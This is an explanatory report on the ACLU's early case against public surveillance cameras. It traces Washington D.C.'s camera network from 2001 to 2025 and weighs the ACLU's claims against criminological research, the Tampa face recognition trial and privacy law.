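# Jay Stanley and the ACLU's early case against public surveillance cameras

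## What did Jay Stanley and the ACLU write about public cameras, and what was Washington building?

Jay Stanley has written about technology and privacy at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US membership organisation that defends constitutional rights, since the early 2000s. The ACLU's staff biography, *Jay Stanley*, lists him as senior policy analyst in the Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project and editor of its blog, Free Future. According to an older ACLU biography, he was previously an analyst at the technology research firm Forrester. During his first years at the ACLU, following the attacks of 11 September 2001, police in several US cities put up street cameras and began to connect them with cameras that other agencies already ran. The ACLU opposed this most visibly in Washington, D.C., where its staff testified against the police cameras at least four times in 2002.

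Closed-circuit television (CCTV) sends video from cameras to a chosen set of viewers or recorders. The cameras discussed here film public places. A camera network links cameras from several places or owners so that staff in one control room can view them all. Critics of such networks warned of mission creep, in which a surveillance tool spreads from its original purpose to others. They also warned of a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful behaviour because someone is, or may be, watching.

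### Washington's network

Washington's Metropolitan Police Department says its officers used CCTV from early 2000 to manage major events and planned to open a new system in late September 2001. They switched it on early, on the morning of 11 September. Most residents learned of it only on 13 February 2002, from a Wall Street Journal article by Jess Bravin. The journalist Declan McCullagh reposted the article's opening to his mailing list (McCullagh (2002), in *Washington DC erects surveillance cam network; EPIC FOIA request*). Hundreds of cameras already covered Metro stations, monuments and schools. The police planned to link them, through a command centre at police headquarters, to new digital cameras over streets, shopping areas and neighbourhoods. Bravin described a camera on the headquarters roof zooming in on a couple on the Capitol steps, half a mile away. The project's head, Stephen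 Gaffigan, told him that city officials had studied Britain's two million cameras and were "intrigued by that model". The system had no face recognition software, which compares a face in an image with stored photographs and scores the similarity. Gaffigan said the police had not decided whether to add it.

Johnny Barnes, who ran the ACLU's Washington affiliate, wrote to the D.C. Council the same day. In the ACLU of the National Capital Area's *Letter to DC City Council on Camera Surveillance System* (2002), he asked for a public hearing and for published rules, since he knew of none. Six days later the police showed the ACLU their equipment, which was less impressive than the newspaper had led people to expect. Stephen M. Block, the affiliate's legislative counsel, called the technology "modest" in *Testimony of Stephen M. Block* (2002). He doubted that anyone could identify a person or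 read a licence plate from the fuzzy pictures on the big screens. The plans that Chief Charles Ramsey described to the visitors mattered more to Block. Ramsey said he would connect the schools and the Metro, expected to add traffic cameras, and planned cameras for Georgetown and for high-crime areas.

Ramsey testified before a House subcommittee on 22 March 2002, in a hearing printed as the House Committee on Government Reform's *Privacy vs. Security* (2003). The subcommittee's chair, Constance Morella, said the system had 13 police cameras and could grow past 1,000. Ramsey answered that he had about a dozen, aimed at likely terrorist targets such as the National Mall and the spaces outside the White House, the Capitol and Union Station. He said officers turned them on only for major events and terrorism alerts. He had no plans to connect private systems, and any agency that shared its cameras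 would control police access to them. But he confirmed that his department had tested the link to the schools' cameras and had opened talks with the Metro. Barnes, who also testified, quoted Ramsey telling the Washington Times that the city "must and will expand its use of surveillance cameras" (Barnes (2002), in *Statement of Johnny Barnes*). The two sides disagreed less about facts than it seemed, because Ramsey was defending the cameras he had, while the ACLU was attacking the network they might become.

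The council regulated the camera system while it was still small. It held a hearing in February, passed an emergency law in March that required the police to submit draft guidelines, and then enacted a statute requiring its approval for police camera rules. It approved the first set on 7 November 2002. *Video Surveillance* (2003), a study by GAO, the investigative office of Congress, describes those rules in detail, but GAO did not test whether officers obeyed them. Only the police chief could authorise use of the system, in writing except in urgent circumstances, and an officer ranked lieutenant or higher had to be in the room. Operators could not zoom in on political leaflets. The police had to destroy recordings after ten business days unless they needed them as evidence, for a lawsuit or for training, and internal auditors had to check compliance every quarter. GAO counted 14 cameras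 by then, up from two in April 2000.

None of this bound the federal government. The US Park Police, which guards the monuments on the Mall, ran a separate system continuously from March 2003, under a draft policy that allowed it to keep recordings for six months. It would not say where its cameras were.

As late as December 2005, the city still ran its own cameras only for their original purpose, during major events and emergencies, according to the privacy group EPIC's *D.C.'s Camera System Should Focus on Emergencies, Not Daily Life* (2005). Then violent crime rose sharply in the summer of 2006, and the council voted 12 to 1 for an emergency bill that included cameras for high-crime neighbourhoods, the Washington Examiner reported in *Council backs crisis crime bill* (2006). The police began installing them that August and had 48 by March 2007, according to the Metropolitan Police Department's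 *Use of Closed Circuit Television (CCTV) to fight crime in DC neighborhoods* (2011). Nobody watched these cameras live, The Washington Times (2006) reported. Officers stored the video for ten days and reviewed it after a crime, a practice that The Georgetown Voice's *State of Alert* (2006) called "passive monitoring". The ten-day limit dates in substance from 2002, though people often associate it with the 2006 rules.

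The next expansion began in May 2008, when Mayor Adrian Fenty's homeland security agency started to merge the cameras of several city departments into one control room. The Los Angeles Times' *D.C. is putting itself under surveillance* reported 4,775 cameras from four agencies, most of them in public schools, and a target of 5,625 from eight. Staff saw 21 feeds at a time, which changed every few seconds. The council had not approved the merger. In a report quoted by The Washington Times (2008), one of its committees complained that the merger would "vitiate the safeguards" it had negotiated for 92 police cameras. On 3 June the council required the merged system to follow the police department's rules until it had approved others.

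A year later, the D.C. Council's *Homeland Security and Emergency Management Agency Use of Video Surveillance Amendment Act* (2009) went further and barred the merged system from using any police or prison cameras. That bar is still law, but under the D.C. Code's *Rules for use of surveillance cameras*, the police keep a right of access to every camera in the merged system, subject to whatever rules govern it.

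The ten-day limit lasted until 2019. The police proposed to keep recordings for up to 90 days and to let a sergeant or a civilian supervise instead of a lieutenant. They received no public comments when they published the proposal in 2018, according to the D.C. Council's *Closed Circuit Television Modernization Rulemaking Approval Emergency Declaration Resolution of 2019* (2019). The ACLU's local affiliate objected at a council session the next year. Moshiree (2019), in *Statement on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union*, pointed out that the old rules already let the police keep any recording that held evidence, so the longer period would mostly add footage of people nobody suspected. The council adopted the change anyway. A month later the mayor announced 140 more cameras without telling the council first, according to Franklin (2020), in *Statement on behalf of New America's Open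 Technology Institute*. Franklin also noted that the city had by then helped pay for 17,408 private security cameras, and she found the rules on police use of them inadequate.

Most of the cameras in the network are now private. The police themselves had about 30 permanent and 300 neighbourhood cameras before the latest expansion, according to Fox News' *Blue city eyes massive surveillance program*. In 2024 they opened a Real-Time Crime Center, and the mayor budgeted $13 million to replace the Metropolitan Police Department's licence plate readers and nearly triple its cameras, to about a thousand. Yet in August 2025 analysts at the centre were watching more than 28,000 public and private cameras around the clock, according to Government Technology's *D.C. Takeover Shows How Cities Can Lose Control of Surveillance*. Businesses and apartment buildings can now share live video with the centre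 through a police programme, and residents can register a doorbell camera so that officers know whom to ask for a recording. The 28,000 figure counts the cameras within the police's reach, including those they don't own, so it isn't directly comparable with the 13 police cameras of 2002, but that reach is what the ACLU had worried about.

President Trump's order of 11 August 2025 placing the city's police under federal direction prompted that article. It was unclear whose rules would then apply to the video. Stanley told Government Technology he doubted that council members, when they paid for the system, had foreseen their data reaching the Trump administration.

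The limits remain recognisable on paper. The Metropolitan Police Department's *CCTV* policy generally allows recordings to be kept for no more than 90 days, requires a sergeant or civilian equivalent to supervise live viewing, and forbids sound recording without a court order. The department publishes the locations of its own cameras, and operators are still not allowed to focus on leaflets.

### Who wrote the ACLU's texts

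Stanley became the ACLU's best-known author on cameras, but he is known to have written only part of its early work on them. The ACLU's list of his work, which runs to March 2025, has two relevant entries from this period, both of which he signed with Barry Steinhardt, the director of the ACLU's technology programme. "Drawing a Blank" (January 2002) covers a failed police trial of face recognition in Tampa, Florida, and "Bigger Monster, Weaker Chains" (January 2003) covers the growth of surveillance in general. Stanley also answered readers' questions about public cameras on washingtonpost.com. The ACLU's *Public Video Surveillance* (2003), a page of links, includes that session without a date. The page is dated May 2003 but also lists a report from spring 2008, so its date does not settle when the session took place.

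Other people argued the case in Washington. Barnes wrote the letter of February 2002 and testified to Congress in March. Block addressed the council in February and December. Steinhardt's testimony for the national organisation at the December hearing is the fullest of these statements (Steinhardt (2002), in *Testimony by ACLU's Barry Steinhardt on Surveillance System before DC City Council*).

The ACLU's *What's Wrong With Public Video Surveillance?* (2002), the text that readers most often meet today, has no named author. It shares whole passages with Steinhardt's testimony: the opening paragraph, a list of five kinds of abuse, a long quotation from the columnist Jacob Sullum, and the closing comparison of benefits and risks. It is not on Stanley's list of blog posts, white papers and reports, but that proves little, because an unsigned web page might not qualify. Still, no ACLU document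 names him as its author, and the page is best treated as the organisation's collective statement.

The page carries two dates from early 2002, but it mentions the 2004 Republican convention and a 2005 British government study, so someone revised it at least three years after it was first published. Its current wording is good evidence of what the ACLU thought in the mid-2000s. Steinhardt's testimony is a safer source for what the ACLU argued in 2002, and where the two texts agree, the passage must date from December 2002 or earlier.

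### How far the objection went

According to both texts, the ACLU had "no objection" to cameras at specific, high-profile public places that terrorists might attack, such as the Capitol. It opposed "the impulse to blanket our public spaces and streets" with cameras. The unsigned page gives four reasons: nobody had proved that cameras worked against crime or terrorism, people with access would abuse them, the law set no adequate limits on their use, and police surveillance would have a chilling effect on public life.

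The list of reasons varied with the speaker. Steinhardt's third reason was that such systems inevitably expand, which the unsigned page includes under the lack of limits. Barnes gave five reasons in March 2002, two of which did not appear later as separate headings: cameras would take money and officers away from neighbourhood policing, and nobody had asked the residents for permission.

The local affiliate also differed from the national office on which cameras to allow. In December 2002 Block offered the council a draft law to ban "general video surveillance", which he defined as the use of remotely operated cameras to view or record activity in outdoor public areas (Block (2002), in *ACLU of National Capital Area testimony on Surveillance System*). The draft allowed cameras in police cars and cameras trained on particular suspects, on the entrances and outside walls of city government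 buildings, on drivers running red lights or speeding, and on congested traffic if they could not identify anyone. It made no exception for landmarks that terrorists might attack, and it required the city to take down any existing general surveillance cameras. By Ramsey's description, the police had aimed their first dozen cameras at such landmarks. Steinhardt's exception, put to the same committee on the same day as Block's bill, would have kept many of those cameras that the bill would have removed.

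## Do public cameras reduce crime or stop terrorists?

The ACLU's first argument against cameras was that they do little to stop terrorists, which is hard to square with Steinhardt's exception for places like the Capitol. The ACLU reasoned that a suicide attacker has no reason to fear being identified afterwards and may even want the television footage. Cameras could still help detectives after an attack, but the ACLU thought that benefit far too small to justify a system as expensive as Britain's. It also argued that cities really put up cameras to reduce petty crime, but that British researchers had found no overall reduction and that people watching the screens lose concentration after about 20 minutes. It concluded that a city would get more safety by spending the money on something else.

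The ACLU cited no research on suicide attackers. Its reasoning hardly needs any for attackers who die in their first attempt, but it is weaker for those who survive. In July 2005, about two weeks after bombers killed 52 people on London's transport system, four more bombs failed to explode fully. The four suspects were alive and could have tried again. Television stations showed camera pictures of them about a day later, as Tanneeru reported for CNN in 2007.

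Two further attacks failed in Britain in June 2007. The ACLU's *Surveillance Cameras and the Attempted London Attacks* (2007) credited alert people in London and airport barriers in Glasgow with stopping them. It argued that even if cameras had helped to identify the attackers, Britain should ask whether it could have bought more security with the same money. That is a reasonable question, but it doesn't justify the fact sheet's description of CCTV as "a failed technology".

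### British research on crime

Stanley and Steinhardt (January 2002) wrote in *Drawing a Blank* that sociological studies in Britain had shown that CCTV did not reduce crime, but they cited only findings from the Scottish Office's research unit. The ACLU's unsigned page quotes criminologists who found "no evidence to suggest that the cameras had reduced crime overall" in a city centre. The page doesn't name their study, but the quotation probably comes from the same unit's 1999 evaluation of Glasgow's cameras. That evaluation was respectable evidence about one city. Crime near the cameras fell no more than in control areas without them, according to a summary by the ACLU of Northern California.

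That August, Welsh and Farrington (2002) published a broader review of the research, *Crime prevention effects of closed circuit television*, for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. They included only evaluations that measured crime before and after cameras were installed, both in the area covered and in a comparable control area. They found 22 and could pool the results of 18. In those 18, crime fell by 4 percent relative to the control areas, an effect that was "very small" but statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it.

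Results varied widely around that average. Crime fell by 41 percent in car parks, but by only about 2 percent in city centres and public housing. Cameras reduced vehicle crime but had no effect on violence. The nine evaluations that found a benefit were all British, and none of the five North American evaluations found one. The car park schemes also included other measures, such as better lighting, so the drop in crime there can't be attributed to cameras alone.

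The ACLU cited this review as finding that cameras did not cut crime, which is wrong as a summary of the whole review. In *What Criminologists and Others Studying Cameras Have Found*, a 2008 ACLU white paper, Biale went further and called the overall effect statistically insignificant, although Welsh and Farrington had reported that it was significant. The ACLU objected mainly to cameras over streets, and a 2 percent reduction in crime would have supported its argument almost as well as no reduction.

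The ACLU's account of the next Home Office study was more accurate. In *Assessing the impact of CCTV*, Gill and Spriggs (2005) compared crime before and after installation for 13 systems, again with control areas. Crime fell substantially relative to the control area in six, but only two of those reductions were statistically significant. Other changes in the area could explain one of the two, and the other was in car parks. Surveys found no statistically significant improvement in how safe people felt.

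Gill and Spriggs nevertheless warned that it would be "too simplistic" to call the cameras "not effective". Many of the systems had vague aims or badly run control rooms, so the researchers were often measuring poor implementation. Overall crime totals also hid successes against particular offences. Recorded crime can also rise because cameras lead people to report more of it. According to a press report reproduced in LCCSA's *In the Media*, 30 cameras in Cambridge had no effect on crime but led to more reports of assault and robbery.

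The ACLU's fallback argument was that cameras "at best" move crime to places without them, which criminologists call displacement. Stanley and Steinhardt had argued the same about criminals who might avoid Tampa's face recognition cameras. Gill and Spriggs looked for displacement and found it uncommon. One system seemed to push crime in general into the surrounding area, another pushed burglary there, and a third moved vehicle crime into the gaps between cameras. Displacement also counts against the claim that cameras don't work, because a criminal who moves to avoid a camera has been deterred by it, if only locally.

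### Tired watchers and the Tampa trial

The 20-minute figure comes from experiments that Sandia National Laboratories ran for the US Department of Energy around 1980. People watched monitors for hours, looking for particular events. After 20 minutes, most people's attention had fallen "well below acceptable levels", according to the government experts the ACLU quoted. The quotation is accurate, but those experts were advising schools, and they recommended cameras anyway, chiefly for the recordings. The finding is a good reason not to pay staff to stare at screens all day, but it doesn't count against cameras like those in Washington's neighbourhoods after 2006, where officers reviewed the video only after a crime.

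Face recognition was supposed to let a computer do part of the watching. On 29 June 2001 police in Tampa, Florida, began using a program called Face-IT on people walking through Ybor City, a nightlife district where they had installed several dozen cameras. The ACLU of Florida requested the records under the state's open-records law on 2 August and followed up in October and November. On 4 December the police handed over the operators' logs for 12 July to 11 August, their agreement with the software's maker, their operating procedure and a training video. Stanley and Steinhardt published their analysis a month later.

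The software measured each face, including the distance between the eyes and the length of the nose, and stored the measurements in a file called a template. It then scored how closely that template matched others made from photographs in a police database. The operator chose a threshold, and any score above it set off an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false positives, which are alarms set off when the two images show different people, but it also causes the system to miss more people who are in the database.

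The logs recorded 14 alarms, all false, on 12, 13, 14 and 20 July. In two cases, the person on the street and the person in the photograph were of opposite sexes. Officers dismissed three more because of obvious differences, such as age or weight, and marked the rest "not subject". The remaining log sheets were blank. Stanley and Steinhardt suggested that either the police had raised the threshold or the operators had decided to record only genuine matches and never had one.

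A detective confirmed to the ACLU that the system had never identified anyone in the database and that the police had not used it since 11 August. He said they had stopped because redrawn police districts required training new officers, and that the department planned to start again. Stanley and Steinhardt doubted that the police would have left a valuable tool idle for that reason. That doubt gained support in 2003, when the Tampa police gave up the software, saying "it's just proven not to have any benefit to us", according to an ACLU press release. The ACLU also reported in the release that Virginia Beach's system had not yet matched anyone, and that a contractor had found the number of false positives "excessive" in a test at Boston's Logan Airport.

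Tampa's lack of hits may also have come from how few faces the system checked, because an operator had to zoom in on each one. A St. Petersburg Times reporter watched an operator capture 457 faces in a night, in a district that about 125,000 people visited on a typical Friday. That is about one visitor in 274. If 100 people from the database had been in the crowd, an operator choosing faces at random would have captured 0.37 of them on average, so even perfect software would usually have had nobody to find. The absence of hits shows that the system was nearly useless as the police ran it, but it is weak evidence about whether the software could recognise a wanted person whose face had been captured.

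The newspaper reported an average of five false alarms a night, or about 1 percent of the 457 faces scanned. If the police had scanned all 125,000 visitors and the rate had held, they would have had nearly 1,400 alarms to check in one night.

Stanley returned to the subject on 13 July 2007 in an ACLU post, "Face Recognition Technology: Still Not Ready for Prime Time". German police had just abandoned a trial at Mainz railway station, which 23,000 commuters used each day. The system had recognised only 30 to 60 percent of the "wanted" people who passed. According to the Bundeskriminalamt's *Photograph-Based Searches*, these were 200 commuters who had volunteered, and the police concluded that the method worked only in suitable conditions, particularly good light. Stanley assumed that the false-positive rate was too high, though nobody had reported the rate. He also wrote that Tampa installed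 its system after 11 September 2001, but police there had stopped using it the month before.

He also suggested that face recognition "may never be good enough for this kind of application". That now looks wrong. A later trial at a Berlin station recognised more than 70 percent of volunteers and picked out the wrong person less than 1 percent of the time, according to Mondaq's *Facial recognition you can run but you cannot hide*. By 2018 the best programs tested by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology failed to find the right person in only about 0.2 percent of searches using good portraits, and the technology has improved since. Street images are still harder because of poor light and awkward angles. Even a small error rate also produces many false alarms in large crowds. At a station as busy as Mainz, a rate of 1 percent would mean 230 a day.

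### Later evaluations in American cities

Most of the evidence on ordinary cameras was British until 2008, when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied San Francisco's 68 cameras. Biale reports their preliminary results, in which property crime fell by 22 percent within 100 feet of the cameras and violent crime did not change significantly. Homicides fell within 250 feet but rose by the same number between 250 and 500 feet, which suggests displacement. Biale cautioned that the fall in property crime might be a fluke. In the final report, the researchers were more confident, writing that for property crime "the system is clearly having an effect". Bauer, an ACLU legal intern, noted this in a review of the research for the ACLU's Massachusetts affiliate.

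San Francisco did not let anyone watch its cameras live. Los Angeles did, and students at the University of Southern California found no significant effect on crime around 11 of its cameras in Hollywood and at a housing project in Watts. The study was small, but the two cities together make it hard to claim that live monitoring is either necessary or sufficient to reduce crime.

A much larger study supports monitoring. In *Evaluating the Use of Public Surveillance Cameras for Crime Control and Prevention*, La Vigne, Lowry and colleagues (2011) studied cameras in Baltimore, Chicago and Washington for the Urban Institute, a research organisation. They compared the change in crime near cameras with the change in similar places without them, and checked whether the crime trend shifted when the cameras began to operate. The US Justice Department paid for most of the work, and the retailer Target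 contributed.

Baltimore had more than 500 cameras, which trained staff watched around the clock, according to the Evidence-Based Policing Matrix's *Micro Places*. Total crime, violent crime and theft fell significantly downtown. In Chicago, crime fell in Humboldt Park but not in West Garfield Park. In Washington, where police recorded the video without watching it live, crime in the areas with cameras ended up at roughly the same level as in the control areas. In a summary published by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, La Vigne concluded that cameras produced significant benefits where cities concentrated them and trained staff watched them routinely. In those cases, the benefits were worth more than the cameras cost, and there was no evidence that crime was displaced.

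The ACLU disputed parts of this. Adam Schwartz, a lawyer at its Illinois affiliate, objected that Humboldt Park was gentrifying during the study and that the researchers had not accounted for that or for other police initiatives there. Bauer suggested that the lack of displacement in Baltimore might reflect a general decline in crime. Both objections are plausible, and comparing three cities that differed in many other ways can't isolate the effect of monitoring. Still, a significant fall in violent crime in downtown Baltimore is hard to reconcile with the ACLU's claim that cameras prevent "at most a few street crimes".

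The broadest review is *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (2019), by Piza and colleagues, including Welsh and Farrington. It pooled 76 evaluations from forty years of research and found that crime fell by about 13 percent relative to control areas. Car parks again showed the largest and most consistent reductions, and residential areas also benefited. Cameras reduced property and drug crime but had no significant effect on violent crime. Systems with live monitoring worked better than passive ones, and cameras worked better alongside several other measures than alone. These findings support the ACLU's doubts about violent crime but contradict its general claim that cameras don't reduce crime.

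### The case that police and officials made

In 2007, Washington's police said, violent crime fell by 19 percent within 250 feet of their neighbourhood cameras, compared with 1 percent in similar areas. Biale objected that the department had not published the detailed figures needed to check this, and the Urban Institute's less favourable findings for the city give that objection some weight.

Officials also valued the cameras for reasons that crime rates don't measure. The Los Angeles Times reported that Washington's cameras had recorded three homicides and an assault on a police officer in 2007. Muriel Bowser, then a council member, said that people at every community meeting she attended told her how the cameras had improved safety. In all but one of the British areas that Gill and Spriggs surveyed, more than 70 percent of residents still supported the cameras after living with them.

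The police's best argument for cameras was that they help solve crimes. Every scheme that Gill and Spriggs studied had passed some pictures to the police, who could use them to identify suspects, rule people out, find witnesses or persuade someone to plead guilty. La Vigne and colleagues found that police and prosecutors in the American cities largely regarded cameras as useful for arrests and prosecutions. Most of this evidence is testimony from people who use the cameras, and some British officers complained of having too many pictures to deal with. The Berkeley researchers did look at investigations and found the cameras of "limited usefulness". None of this shows how many crimes cameras help to solve, and the ACLU's dismissal of that benefit was no better supported than the police's praise for it.

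### What else the money could buy

The ACLU argued that Britain was wasting money on CCTV, which it said took about 20 percent of the country's criminal justice budget. The claim appears without a source in both its July 2007 fact sheet and its unsigned page, which refers readers to the fact sheet. The figure can't be right, because Biale put British government spending on CCTV at more than £500 million between 1995 and 2005, or roughly £50 million a year. If that were a fifth of the criminal justice budget, the whole budget would have been £250 million a year, but Britain spent billions on its police alone. Councils later spent £515 million in four years, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Councils Spend £515m on CCTV in Four Years*, but even that would have paid for only 4,121 constables, in a country with well over 100,000 police officers.

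The figure may be a garbled version of a real one. In the 1990s John Major's government devoted more than three-quarters of its crime-prevention budget to CCTV, as Jeffrey Rosen wrote in a 2001 New York Times Magazine article copied on the web page *The WTC Attack, Sep 11 2001*. Crime prevention was a small part of Britain's criminal justice spending, but writers repeatedly missed the distinction. Biale gave the share as 78 percent of the "criminal justice budget", and even Piza and colleagues called it three-quarters of the Home Office's budget.

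The argument about value for money doesn't depend on that number. Gill and Spriggs estimated that the schemes where crime had fallen relative to the control area prevented 320 crimes in a year, at a cost of about £6,166 per crime, and they warned that some of those reductions might be due to chance. The estimated benefits exceeded the costs in only a few places, such as car parks with a high risk of crime. La Vigne's results were more favourable, but they apply to cameras that are concentrated in the right places and watched by trained, paid staff.

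The ACLU of Northern California proposed street lighting as a better use of the money. Lighting had reduced crime by an average of 20 percent across 13 British and American evaluations. That is higher than the average reductions found for cameras, 4 percent in 2002 and 13 percent in 2019, although researchers measured lighting and cameras in different places. A city may not have to choose between them, since many of the largest reductions credited to cameras came from car parks that had also improved their lighting.

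## How could public cameras harm people who have done nothing wrong?

The ACLU's other objections, to abuse, weak legal limits and the chilling effect, would apply even if cameras did reduce crime. They concern people the police have no reason to watch, such as a shopper, a teenager waiting for a bus or a demonstrator.

### Five kinds of abuse

The ACLU's unsigned page describes criminal, institutional, personal, discriminatory and voyeuristic abuse. Its example of criminal abuse is from 1997, when a senior Washington police official looked up the licence plates of cars parked at a gay club, researched the owners and tried to blackmail the married ones. For personal abuse, it cites a Detroit Free Press finding that Michigan officers had used a police database to help themselves or their friends stalk women, threaten drivers after traffic disputes and track estranged spouses.

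Neither case involved a camera, so they support the claim about cameras only by analogy. They show that some officers misuse the information available to them. The analogy is closer in the Washington case, because the blackmailer needed to know whose cars were outside the club, and a camera over the street could have shown him the plates without a visit.

The ACLU's example of institutional abuse dates from the era of the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War, when the FBI and many police departments illegally spied on political activists and harassed them. They did this without networks of street cameras, so this example, too, supports the case against cameras only by analogy.

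Camera operators can use public cameras for voyeurism. In 2004, New York police in a helicopter were supposed to be monitoring crowds at the Republican convention but pointed an infrared camera at a couple on a rooftop balcony. EPIC adds that four security officers in Merseyside, England, were charged with voyeurism in 2005 for allegedly using street cameras to spy on a woman in her home.

### Inside three British control rooms

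The ACLU relied on research based on direct observation of camera operators for its figures on race and voyeurism. *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance*, by Norris and Armstrong, describes a study in which an observer spent 592 hours beside 25 operators between May 1995 and April 1996. The operators worked in three control rooms, which covered a big city's centre, an affluent county town and a poor, ethnically diverse inner-city high street. The observer took notes whenever an operator watched a person or group for more than a minute or someone outside the room, such as a police officer, asked for the surveillance, which happened 888 times.

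Only about a quarter of the people watched had attracted attention by their behaviour. In one case, two operators saw a young black man and a friend look into a bag, exchange a piece of paper and slap hands. They suspected a drug deal and followed the black man to a clothes shop, where he worked as a sales assistant.

According to the ACLU's page, camera operators watched Black people 1.5 to 2.5 times as often as their share of the population would predict. The ACLU took this figure accurately from *Surveillance, Order and Social Control* (Norris 1997), a report to the study's funder. The calculation depends on an estimate of who used each area. According to Statewatch's *UK*, the researchers estimated this cautiously and found the larger disparity in the county town.

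Differences in behaviour don't seem to explain the disparity. Operators had no obvious reason for watching 68 percent of the Black people they selected, compared with 35 percent of the white people. They also watched Black people for longer. Some operators used racist language, and at the inner-city site, the police officer who set up the scheme told staff to give priority to Black youths. That instruction is better evidence of institutional abuse of cameras than anything the ACLU cited under that heading.

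Norris and Armstrong also point out that Black people made up 32 percent of those watched but only 9 percent of those arrested. This comparison is weaker than it looks because only 12 incidents led to any arrest. None of those incidents was at the inner-city site, where operators had orders to watch Black youths but the police often failed to respond to calls.

The ACLU's page misreports the figure on women when it says that "one in 10 women were targeted for entirely voyeuristic reasons". The 10 percent refers to targeted surveillances of women, not to women in general, and women were the main target in only 7 percent of cases. The researchers identified a main target 711 times, so women were the target in about 50 cases, and about five of those were voyeuristic.

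Five cases in 592 hours hardly justify the ACLU's word "frequently", although some operators may have restrained themselves because a researcher was beside them. At one site, however, staff had compiled a tape of sexual encounters, many of them in parked cars, and an operator said that bored police officers sometimes phoned to ask for live pictures.

The 888 surveillances led to only 45 police deployments, so most of the innocent people whom operators followed probably never found out. Norris and Armstrong reply that a teenager who notices camera after camera turning towards him learns that he isn't trusted. That is plausible, but they imagined the scene. Norris wrote that researchers still needed to study how heavily watched people experience surveillance.

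### Growing power and missing rules

Abuse matters more when nobody can detect or punish it. In *Bigger Monster, Weaker Chains*, Stanley and Steinhardt (2003) argued that American surveillance technology was becoming more powerful as the laws restraining it grew weaker.

Stanley and Steinhardt gave three reasons for the growth of video surveillance. Digital technology was making cameras, transmission and storage cheaper, control rooms like Washington's were bringing together pictures from scattered cameras, and many people assumed, without examining the evidence, that cameras provided security. Stanley and Steinhardt foresaw one-dollar cameras throughout cities, wireless links to a police centre, and video stored indefinitely that software could search by face. They also expected failures to lead to more surveillance, because once a country had chosen to seek security through cameras, they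 wrote, the pressure to make the system work would become overwhelming.

Their evidence that the law was weakening came mostly from other kinds of surveillance. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 had given the FBI easier access to personal records and loosened the rules on wiretaps. New Justice Department guidelines in May 2002 let FBI agents infiltrate any event open to the public. The law had never limited street cameras much, and the council in Washington had just added some limits. The ACLU's unsigned page describes the problem with cameras more exactly, as a lack of "general, legally enforceable rules".

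The ACLU wanted the law to set out when police could record, how long they could keep the video, and which other agencies or members of the public could see it. It also wanted a way to check that the rules were followed, and punishments for breaking them. It wanted the public to agree on what cameras should be able to do, including whether they should be able to read a pamphlet from a mile away, see in the dark or recognise faces. It noted that the law had long restricted sound recording without consent and saw no reason to treat video differently.

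Block's draft bill for Washington would have turned many of these wishes into law. It banned general video surveillance and the use of biometric software, such as face recognition, in connection with it. City officials could watch another owner's live video only in emergencies that threatened someone's life or safety, and only if the city could legally have operated the camera itself. Violators would face administrative and criminal penalties, and victims could sue.

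The penalties mattered because police departments could otherwise write rules and ignore them. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, said at the Department of Homeland Security's workshop *CCTV: Developing Privacy Best Practices* (2007) that 70 percent of jurisdictions with CCTV had no policy for it, and that those with policies usually set no penalties. A speaker on the US Park Police's rules did not know of anyone who had been punished under them.

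### Hilden's criticism

In *The ACLU on Surveillance*, the lawyer and columnist Julie Hilden (2003) reviewed *Bigger Monster, Weaker Chains* a week after the ACLU published it. She praised its account of how separate technologies combine but thought its remedies unrealistic. Americans wanted protection from terrorism, she argued, and the ACLU offered them no effective alternative that would respect privacy. She also complained that the ACLU never explained which technologies the law should restrict, or how.

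Going by the report alone, she was largely right. Its specific proposal for cameras is one sentence long and would set binding rules on when police use them, how long they store images and who they share them with. Steinhardt had described a different aim in an email that McCullagh (2003) posted as *ACLU surveillance report*. He wrote that people saw little harm in each new invasion of privacy on its own, so the ACLU had to "shift the terms of the debate".

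Block had given a fuller answer a month before the report, in a bill that detailed which cameras would be legal. It was too strict for the council, but less ambitious controls have since become law elsewhere. According to Hogan Lovells' *Surveillance report*, at least 15 jurisdictions have passed ordinances giving communities some control over police surveillance, including rules on disclosing purchases. Hilden was too pessimistic in predicting that nobody would ever adopt the ACLU's suggestions.

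Hilden also thought the ACLU contradicted itself by calling surveillance both useless and dangerous. It can be both, because finding an unknown terrorist in a crowd is much harder than following a known activist, and unreliable face recognition can harm the people it misidentifies. But Hilden was right that calling surveillance useless allowed the ACLU to avoid the difficult question of how much safety people should give up for privacy when surveillance does work. She also sensibly suggested giving camera operators breaks and rotating them to deal with fatigue.

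Finally, Hilden complained that the report neglected the most likely victims, Arabs and Muslims. The report opens with two imagined scenarios. In one, police question a Black man because he visited a white suburb. In the other, a shop identifies a tourist looking in its window. The report directly mentions Muslim worshippers only once, in a phrase about FBI agents scanning identity cards at an "Islamic prayer service". Hilden's own example, a face recognition camera outside a mosque, would have made the danger of discrimination clearer.

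### Can people expect privacy in public?

A common defence of street cameras is that people in public have no privacy to lose, since anyone may look at them. American courts had largely accepted this. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but under *Katz v. United States* (1967), the police conduct a search only if they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society considers reasonable. As Slobogin explained at the workshop, the Supreme Court applied this test in 1983 to officers who had followed a car with a radio beeper. The Court found no search, because a driver can't reasonably expect privacy on public roads, but it left open whether "dragnet" surveillance would be different.

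Stanley and Steinhardt gave the example of a woman who drives to a shop, meets a friend for coffee, visits a museum and goes home. Strangers see her throughout the day, but only she knows how she spent all of it. Her privacy depends on practical obscurity, the protection people have when information about them exists but is too hard to find or examine. Linked cameras could remove that protection even if they showed only what a passer-by could have seen.

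Deirdre Mulligan, a law professor at Berkeley, said at the workshop that someone in a park can usually see a police officer who is watching and act accordingly, but a camera conceals its operator. It can also leave a permanent record. She said a camera installed on her campus could capture the text message a person was typing, and that she could have operated it from Estonia.

These replies are strong arguments against a network that can identify people and follow them from place to place, but much weaker against a single camera whose recordings the police soon erase. Police could not have reconstructed the woman's day from the 14 cameras Washington had in 2003, and Norris had found that British operators rarely knew who they were watching. Stanley and Steinhardt were describing a danger that would grow with the technology.

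The Supreme Court later accepted part of their reasoning. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a phone's location records, even though the phone's owner may have spent much of that time in public. But the Court said it was not calling into question conventional tools such as security cameras.

### Do cameras change lawful behaviour?

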